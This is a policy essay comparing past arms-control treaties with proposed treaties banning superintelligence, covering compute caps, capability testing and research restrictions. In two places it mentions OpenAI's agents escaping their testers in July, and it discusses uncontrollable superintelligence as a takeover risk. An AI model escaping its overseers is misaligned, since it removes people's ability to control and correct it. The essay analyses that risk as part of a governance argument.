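In *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the AI policy publication Transformer described three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI that were before members of Congress in early December 2026. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None is law, and none goes as far as the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

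Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models, without being told to, harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, the power it would need to carry out an international slowdown. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time given how fast AI is improving.

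A law of this kind would make an American promise more believable. Chinese negotiators have little reason to trust a pledge to limit models if the American government has no legal power to limit its own companies. Evaluators already working inside the laboratories would also give Washington its own evidence about whether developers were in control of their models, so it would not have to rely on what the companies choose to disclose.

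Many Americans are already worried about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from the month before, cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

On these figures, a president who proposed a slowdown would start with many sympathetic voters, but those voters might not accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres or choose a candidate because of AI. Worry about AI is also much more common among voters than among Republican politicians, and the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so it would need far more Republican support than that unless one party won an extraordinary majority.

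## Arms treaties that held and arms treaties that failed

Other rivals have tried to limit weapons that both sides feared, as the United States and China would be doing with superintelligence. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. Agreements that rivals accepted freely and then kept are rarer.

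### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had about nine atomic bombs and no other country had any. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was running, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Any state that broke the rules would face punishment, and no member of the Security Council could veto that punishment.

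The Soviet Union replied five days later with much the same steps in the opposite order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks, then discuss inspection. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the United States kept its bombs until some unspecified date, and the United States would always know how to make more. The Soviet proposal required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

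In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because Moscow could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and by 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads. A better offer might not have prevented this, since Stalin's bomb programme was already under way, with help from spies in the American one. But Baruch had asked the weaker side to take its risks first, and a leading AI power could easily make the same mistake.

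### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, Britain, the United States and Japan were building battleships they could hardly afford. At a conference in Washington in 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping 66 of them, finished and unfinished. The 1922 treaty allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and, with a few exceptions, stopped their construction for ten years. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American total partly because Britain and the United States promised not to fortify new bases in much of the western Pacific. American codebreakers had also been reading Japan's telegrams and knew the lowest ratio its delegates could accept.

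The treaty did not provide for inspectors, and it did not need them because battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship "from one source or another". Spies could miss small excesses in tonnage, but the Admiralty thought these hardly mattered.

The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on battleships held for about 14 years, although navies shifted some spending to cruisers. The treaty ended because Japan no longer wanted it, as its military leaders had come to see their smaller allowance as a humiliation. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left at the end of 1936, so the other powers had two years' warning. Japan then built the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the old maximum size.

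### Why battleships and not aircraft

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces but agreed on none. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the difference to what each side would have had to reveal. A factory that made airliners could quickly switch to making bombers, so a limit on military aircraft would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspectors because it did not trust Germany. Britain refused because inspectors would have found how few weapons it had in stock, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it would have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

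An agreement must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that its rival gains an advantage in a later war. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. States can make a deal without inspectors if spies and satellites provide enough information. Otherwise, a deal is possible only where inspectors would learn little besides whether the state is complying.

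Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's weapons programmes by 1996, but he kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a Chinese or American laboratory that turned inspectors away might be hiding a forbidden model, or it might only be protecting military work on the same site.

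### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which entered into force in 1970, most states promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five that had tested them before 1967 promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts nuclear material from civilian reactors and fuel plants. They track it closely because the agency estimates that eight kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

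In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining in 1991.

The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted few nuclear powers and pressed their own allies not to build weapons. The United States made South Korea and Taiwan abandon weapons programmes while continuing to protect both governments. For two decades, inspections covered mainly the sites that governments had declared, which allowed Iraq to run a secret bomb programme as a member in good standing. Inspectors learned its extent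 only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The IAEA then drew up stronger inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, which more than 140 states have brought into force.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Comparing the bans on biological and chemical weapons is almost a controlled test of the effect of inspections, because only the chemical ban has inspectors. Both bans cover weapons that people find repellent and that generals have often found unreliable, and both affect large civilian industries.

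President Richard Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because he had concluded that a country with nuclear weapons did not need them. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

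The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's records. Within about two years of signing, it began a vast expansion of its secret biological weapons programme, much of it under a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, estimated that the programme employed about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet authorities blamed on contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

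Negotiators later spent years on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the United States rejected it in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives some of the reasons: companies wanted to protect trade secrets, governments wanted to protect their biodefence work, and states disagreed over export controls. The technology also made agreement harder, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

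Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their stocks and factories, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to check the declarations and watch the destruction. By July 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that members had declared, although the United States finished 11 years after its extended deadline. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none has done so.

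Two features helped win over the chemical industry, which could have defeated the treaty. The convention limits what inspectors may see in commercial plants. It also restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American firms stood to lose sales if the United States stayed out. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricts trade in substances that destroy the ozone layer. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect.

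The Chemical Weapons Convention has not stopped every attack. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but its forces went on using sarin and chlorine. Members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. Russia declared in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole arsenal, and the next year its operatives used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Inspectors are much better at counting declared stocks than at finding a small hidden one. The other members could tolerate that weakness because a few kilograms of nerve agent cannot decide a war between great powers.

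### Missiles, from INF to New START

The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but agreed to limit missiles in 1972. By then satellites could count missile silos, and military missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, so neither country had to admit inspectors.

Medium-range missiles on trucks were harder to count because they could move at night. In the first round of talks on them, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded the right to inspect any missile site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because it would let Soviet inspectors into the most secret American plants. In the second round, they asked for continuous access to only one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without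 revealing the design of permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991.

Vaynman thinks that political upheaval also helped. American officials could not read the new Soviet leader's intentions, while Soviet advisers were trying to work out how the Iran–Contra scandal and the loss of the Senate would affect Reagan. In her account, a government won't sign a treaty if it is sure its rival will cheat, but once it begins to doubt this, a treaty with strict inspections becomes worth the risk. This is mildly encouraging for a superintelligence treaty, because the outlook could improve quickly after a change of leader, even before the two sides trust each other.

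The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 and its successors then cut long-range forces. New START, which took effect in 2011, allowed the United States and Russia to deploy up to 1,550 warheads each, on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Each could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and together they carried out 328 inspections. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to around 12,000, though the end of the Cold War caused much of that decline and the two countries made some of the cuts without a treaty.

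The INF Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after years of accusing Russia of building a banned cruise missile. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of Covid-19. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency measures in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes arms control as already precarious before the invasion.

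### After New START

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, no treaty limited the US and Russian nuclear arsenals, the world's two largest, for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant wrote that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington had declined because it wanted a better agreement that included China (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

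Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks.

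China has little reason to accept a cap. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump told Fox News that when he asks China to stop building, China asks whether he will give up 2,000 warheads. In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate, according to Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

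Japan had the same complaint about its naval ratio. It is hard to persuade a country that is catching up to accept a limit that would keep it behind, and China is catching up in both AI and nuclear warheads.

### What the research says about success

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared past successes and failures and concluded that a ban must be both desirable and feasible. Desirability depends on how useful states think a weapon is compared with how horrible they think it is, and feasibility depends on whether they can agree on the limits and keep to them. Poison gas was horrible and not very useful, whereas the atomic bomb was more horrible but so useful that the states that had it kept it.

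In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied more systematically when arms control is feasible. They examined 24 weapon technologies since the sixteenth century, assessing how easily an observer can tell each one's military uses from its civilian ones and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will discover more secrets in the process if the technology is widely used.

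Vaynman and Volpe counted some technologies more than once because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases. In two of them, including long-range missiles after 1970, the technology was easy to recognise and had few uses, and states reached agreements most easily. In another 16, such as warships, it was easy to recognise but in wide use, so states relied on spies or tightly restricted inspections. In six, including nuclear technology, it was hard to recognise but not in wide use. A civilian enrichment plant can make bomb fuel, but inspectors who visit one learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could let them in. In the last five, including cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology, the technology was both hard to recognise and in wide use, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone. Only one of these five produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons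 Convention, and it has no inspectors.

They expect AI to fall in the dead zone. They suggest that states instead agree on how to use such technologies, but admit that nobody could then respond to a violation until the damage was done. A response that late might be tolerable for cyberattacks, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that its makers could not control.

Katzke and Futerman hoped that superintelligence would be an exception because a project to build it would stand out from ordinary AI, but such a project would now stand out much less. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the powers of the 1920s could have made limits on tanks and military trucks easy to check by banning all motor vehicles, but nobody wanted to give up civilian ones. The MIRI agreement takes roughly this approach to AI. It forbids any training run above a certain size, whatever its purpose, so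 inspectors would not have to judge whether a model was military or civilian. To accept such a ban, governments would have to value avoiding superintelligence more than the products they would give up.

Other scholars put more weight on motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several aims at once. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, for example, satisfied people who wanted disarmament, stability or an advantage over the other side. *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) argues that no meaningful agreement is possible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while China and Russia want to overturn it. The INF Treaty counts against so strong a claim, because Reagan signed it with a country he had called an evil empire. Trachtenberg's argument is stronger as a warning about how long such treaties last.

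### The six cases and superintelligence compared

The table's entries are judgements, and historians would dispute several of them.

| | Military value of what states gave up | Ease of detecting cheating | States able to build it | Benefits for members | Response to cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baruch Plan** | Very high | Low without foreign control of mines and plants | One, with another three years behind | Shared atomic energy, later an end to American bombs | Punishment without a veto |
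| **Washington Naval Treaty** | High | High, even without inspectors | Five | Large savings, fewer rival bases in the Pacific | Build more ships |
| **NPT** | Very high, though few members had a bomb programme | Medium at declared sites, low elsewhere | Perhaps 15 to 25, by Kennedy's estimate | Civilian technology, neighbours without bombs | Sanctions, and in a few cases air strikes |
| **Biological Weapons Convention** | Low for the United States, higher for the Soviet Union | Very low | Dozens | Few | A complaint that the accused may veto |
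| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | Low against protected troops | High for declared stocks, low for small hidden ones | Dozens | Trade in chemicals | Loss of votes, sanctions |
| **Missile treaties** | High, but thousands of warheads remained | High for silos, medium for mobile missiles | Two that mattered | Equal limits, knowledge of the rival's forces | Build in reply, or withdraw |
| **Ban on superintelligence** | Possibly decisive, or negative if nobody can control it | High for large data centres, low for research | Two now, more later | Survival, access to permitted AI | Must come before the system is finished |

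Superintelligence's military value seems to make it harder to ban than anything in the table except the atomic bomb in 1946. States have usually given up weapons for which they had a substitute. Nixon could give up anthrax weapons because the United States had hydrogen bombs. The missile treaties never required either side to disarm. A ban on superintelligence would require states to give up something that might outclass every weapon they own, without a substitute.

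Superintelligence does not exist yet, so no army depends on it and no general would lose a command if it were banned. States have occasionally banned a weapon before anyone deployed it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits nuclear weapons in orbit, and for most of the time since, it has held without inspectors. States could agree to it easily because missiles on the ground could do the same job. Resistance to a ban on superintelligence would come mostly from commercial interests. AI companies hope to earn enormous sums from models close to the limit a ban would set. The shipyards affected by the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no market that large outside the navy.

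Some parts of AI development are easier to detect than others, as was true of the weapons in earlier treaties. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because, like a battleship, it is large, expensive and slow to build. The work inside it is harder to judge, as it was in an aircraft factory in 1921, because permitted and prohibited work can look alike. Research on algorithms is closer to biological weapons research, which is hard to detect, because it may need only a few clever people and a modest number of chips.

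The number of capable states is more favourable, because two countries lead, as in the missile treaties, and two can bargain more easily than twenty. But this advantage would fade. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would reach today's frontier in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would then need a treaty more like the NPT, although unlike the nuclear powers in that treaty, they would be asking others to give up only what they had given up themselves.

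An AI treaty could offer its members access to chips and good permitted models. Poorer countries joined the NPT partly to get reactors, and many would value these benefits at least as much. But because AI is commercially valuable, a country that stops improving it may give up medicines, profits and growth, whereas a country loses no income by staying without nuclear weapons.

The comparison between arms treaties and a ban on superintelligence is weakest when it comes to cheating. The world survived the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, which breached a treaty for nearly two decades, as well as North Korea's bomb and Russia's prohibited cruise missile. In each case other states had time to sanction the cheat, arm themselves or live with the result. A single successful violation of a ban on superintelligence could leave nobody able to respond.

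Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model shows what this does to a deal. Suppose that a state is thinking of cheating in secret. In each period, its project succeeds with probability λ. If the project does not succeed, the other side detects it with probability τ. Let S be the most that the deal can offer a state for complying, G the gain from success compared with being caught, and k the cost of the project per period. If delay matters little, the state will comply when

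[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the chance that cheating ends the deal, multiplied by what the cheat would then lose. The right side is the expected gain from trying. With the invented values λ = 0.1, S = 10 and k = 1, a state that values success at 50 complies as long as the chance of detection is at least one in three. If it values success at 120, the right side is 11 and the left side can't exceed 10, so the state would cheat even if detection were certain, despite having only a one-in-ten chance of success.

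Suppose the treaty makes the project much slower, so that λ falls to 0.02. With the prize still at 120, a detection rate of about 12% is enough. When the prize is very large, keeping every state far from success therefore does more good than improving detection. The naval treaty worked partly because battleships took a long time to build.

Daley also questions whether the motive behind some nuclear agreements would apply to AI. Those agreements rested on parity, because each side knew it could not stop the other from destroying it. A state that expected AI to give it a lasting monopoly would have no such reason for restraint.

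### The wartime alliance as a model

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that its proposed agreement should be compared to a military alliance that rivals form against a common enemy, not to non-proliferation. Non-proliferation keeps a dangerous technology away from terrorists and minor states while the great powers go on developing it, whereas MIRI's agreement would stop the great powers too. Athens and Sparta joined forces against Persia. The Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, welcomed the Soviet Union as an ally on the day Germany invaded it.

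The comparison to a wartime alliance explains some things that arms control does not. Allies in a war don't need to like each other or agree about the future. They also accept sacrifices that no peacetime treaty would impose. According to the essay, the Second World War took more than 40% of American GDP at its peak. If Washington and Beijing came to see superintelligence as they once saw Hitler or imperial Japan, giving up some economic growth would seem minor.

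The essay acknowledges the objection that the threat is not clear, not external and perhaps not defeatable. It replies that the threat should become clearer with time, and that a data centre full of artificial geniuses is easy to imagine as a hostile foreign country.

The essay's own historical examples make the problem of clarity look serious. Britain and France tried to form an alliance with the Soviet Union in the summer of 1939, when Hitler's intentions were already widely known, but the talks failed and Stalin made a pact with Hitler instead. The Soviet Union changed sides only when Germany invaded it, and the United States entered the war only after Pearl Harbor. Rivals often wait for an attack before they unite. An incident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July could serve as a warning, but after an attack by a true superintelligence, it might be too late to unite.

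A more important difference is that the threat could come from within an AI coalition. Any member could hope to build a superintelligence, keep it under control and dominate its partners. None of the wartime Allies could have gained in this way from the threat that united them, Hitler. They behaved badly when they faced a similar choice over the atomic bomb, racing each other for it despite their common enemy. The United States and Britain developed the bomb together without telling their Soviet ally, and Soviet spies stole the plans.

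Wartime alliances are also short. The longest in the essay's list, between the Chinese Nationalists and Communists, nominally lasted ten years, but Nationalist troops killed thousands of Communist soldiers in 1941, partway through. The essay concedes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. A halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades, and the longer it succeeded, the less visible the danger would become.

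The wartime model therefore explains how an agreement might begin better than it explains how to run one. Fear could get rivals to negotiate much faster than ordinary diplomacy would, but they would still need limits and inspections, which allied armies never asked of one another.

In Shenzhen in November, Xi also invoked the Second World War, calling China, Russia and the United States its "main victors". A Kremlin aide had spoken beforehand of the spirit of their wartime alliance. The three governments have lived with the danger of nuclear war for decades, but their joint statement contained no limit on nuclear weapons.

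## What the treaty would forbid

A ban on superintelligence has to stop developers before they build it, so it needs a limit they can recognise in advance. Drafters have based limits on the computing power used to train a model, what the model can do, and the kind of research people do. Most drafts rely mainly on computing power and use the other two to make up for its weaknesses.

### Limits on computing power

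*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most would regulate models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. Extra computation tends to make a model more capable, and officials can count the chips that supply it. Other measures, such as the quality of training data or the design of a model, are harder to use because nobody has a standard way to score them.

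Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit computation instead. Their precedent for a numerical cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

The 2023 draft by Miotti sets two limits. Above 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules, such as outside audits and estimates of the risk of an accident. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would forbid anyone to develop, possess or use a model. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models exceeded that level, so the draft would now outlaw the leading commercial chatbots.

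The MIRI agreement also sets its ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but applies it only to new training, so people could keep using existing models. The agreement's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology. Training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit the code and data in advance, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors. The earlier MIRI draft on If Anyone Builds It treated 30 days of silence as consent.

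A tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. The weights of many such models are public, so governments can't stop people from running them, but they could stop anyone from making large changes to them. The limit applies to each run, and negotiators would have to decide whether to count several smaller runs on the same model together.

The agreement also requires states to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues wanted a limit that hobbyists would not exceed by accident. They expect even this limit to be hard to enforce and say it might have to fall to eight H100s.

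The limits on training and on clusters are meant to work together, so that a forbidden training run would take years on an unregistered cluster. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might achieve 40% of that in practice, so sixteen of them would perform about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, an unregistered cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for forbidden runs, though it could still reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for runs that need permission, in about 18 days.

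| FLOP used in training | Time on 16 H100s | Rules and models at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2 days | Miotti's draft begins to require safety measures |
| 10²² | 18 days | The MIRI agreement begins to require permission |
| 10²³ | 6 months | The MIRI agreement bans further training of older models |
| 10²⁴ | 5 years | Both drafts ban new models |
| 3–5 × 10²⁴ | 15–25 years | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B |
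| 10²⁵ | 50 years | EU law assumes "systemic risk"; about 30 models had passed this level by 2025 |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | Probable size of the largest models of 2026 |

The last row is a rough estimate, because the leading companies seldom publish these figures. If training runs have kept growing at their long-term rate, the largest models of 2026 used about 10²⁷ FLOP. Anthropic's total computing supply suggests a similar figure for its Mythos model. Even if this estimate is ten times too high, the largest models used a hundred times as much computation as either draft would allow.

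The times in the table also depend on how precisely the chips calculate. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and would run the chips at 50% of their maximum speed. The same 16 chips would then reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Precision also affects what a treaty covers. Miotti's draft defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a developer could argue that most of a modern training run does not count. The MIRI agreement avoids this problem by counting operations in whatever format the developer uses.

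### How quickly a fixed limit weakens

A FLOP limit weakens with time, because better algorithms get more out of the same computation. The cap on nuclear tests could stay at 150 kilotons because a kiloton does the same damage in any year. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. After a little over six years at that rate, a run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would do what a run of 10²⁷ FLOP does today. A developer could then legally train a model as capable as the largest of 2026.

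To prevent this, the parties would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year. By the fifth year it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the level above which the MIRI agreement now requires permission, and 16 H100s could reach it in about a week. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that the danger would eventually extend to ordinary consumer computers, which they do not want governments to monitor.

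Better algorithms may already have used up some of the safety margin in the MIRI agreement. The agreement sets its ban slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used for DeepSeek-V3, partly to leave room for such improvements. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer could match that model with 10²⁴ FLOP a year later.

Progress now seems faster than when researchers made the threefold estimate, although the newer studies measure capability, not efficiency. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. It attributed the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9 times on a combined index of benchmarks, with a 95% confidence interval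 of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident the acceleration is not explained by faster growth in training computation. Better algorithms probably explain part of it, though better data or closer tuning to the benchmarks could also contribute. If algorithms now gain in six months what they used to gain in a year, efficiency improves ninefold a year instead of threefold. In about three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that matches today's largest.

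The drafts allow changes to the limits. Miotti's draft requires a yearly review, which may be too infrequent, since Scholefield and colleagues cite researchers who recommend one every couple of months. Under the MIRI agreement, the head of the technical body can lower a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both the United States and China approve it. Either country could therefore let the limits weaken by withholding approval, and might well be tempted to, since every reduction would outlaw previously legal training. Negotiators could instead make the limits fall automatically each year unless both countries voted to keep them unchanged.

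### Limits on what models can do

A limit on capability would not weaken as algorithms improved, because an ability is just as dangerous when it takes less computing to produce. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues propose in the same paper, would use the amount of computing only to select which models to test. AI safety institutes such as Britain's would set the threshold and repeatedly test each model above it during training, with access to its inner workings. If they found an unacceptable risk that people would misuse the model or lose control of it, the states in the treaty would have to make the developer pause.

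Several other proposals would let an international laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes no such exception, so it avoids the risk that worries Dean Ball, which is handing the most powerful AI to an official institution. It should also be easier to sign than an outright ban, because it wouldn't pause development until someone found a danger. A government that thought the warnings were exaggerated could join expecting that the pause would never come.

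The treaty would depend, however, on tests that are still unreliable. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's score, and no one can list in advance every ability that might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues note that Britain's institute says its tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

Even an accurate score can be hard to interpret. Luca Righetti, a researcher cited by Scholefield and colleagues, argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer difficult biology questions without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti recommends designing tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a controlled trial of whether AI lets non-experts do such work. But these trials are slow, and a developer might have a stronger model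 before one finished.

Governments would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that governments will need proof of danger before they act, whereas Miotti wants developers to prove that their models are safe. Regulators in other dangerous industries can set numerical targets for risk. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 per year. No one can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty says that the institutes should be convinced a model's risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable. Many tests would probably leave them unsure, and the proposal does not say what should happen then.

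Rivalry between states would make the tests harder to trust. Governments might give only their own institutes access to a model's weights, so each country would have to accept the others' results. The United States, for example, would then rely on a Chinese institute to report that a Chinese model was too dangerous to develop further.

The most serious weakness of capability tests is that they require a model that already exists, at least in part. This may be acceptable for a model that could help terrorists, because the developer can withhold it once the tests reveal the problem. It is much less acceptable for a model that might escape its testers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Capability tests are therefore a useful addition to a limit on computation but a poor replacement for one.

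### Limits on research

The MIRI agreement restricts research in order to stop algorithms from improving, which they can do suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and their largest version took only about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s could do that training in an hour, and no proposed limit would have applied to it.

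The agreement restricts four kinds of work:

- methods for training general-purpose AI that would make it significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to train
- ways of training across many separate sites, or of evading the FLOP limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Training across separate sites could get around the limit on clusters. Ten people with 16 H100s each could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months if their chips could work together efficiently over the internet. More efficient chips would also use less electricity, which would make a data centre easier to hide.

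An international office would classify restricted work as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision. States would have to outlaw prohibited work and punish people who did it, and could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish it. The agreement would exempt research on particular applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis, climate modelling and robots built for specific tasks, as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. The restrictions could also extend to approaches unlike today's, such as AI modelled closely on the brain, if those approaches seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

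Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. In defence of the ban, they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI, so it would directly affect a small part of science. They also note that governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Whether this is constitutional remains unsettled. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A ban on publishing AI algorithms would raise the same question about free speech and affect far more publications.

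These precedents show that governments can impose such rules but, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, not that the rules would work. Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules, but strong encryption still spread around the world. Like encryption, a better training algorithm is an idea that someone can write down and send abroad in seconds. Nuclear secrets were easier to protect because a person who learned them still needed uranium or plutonium to build a bomb.

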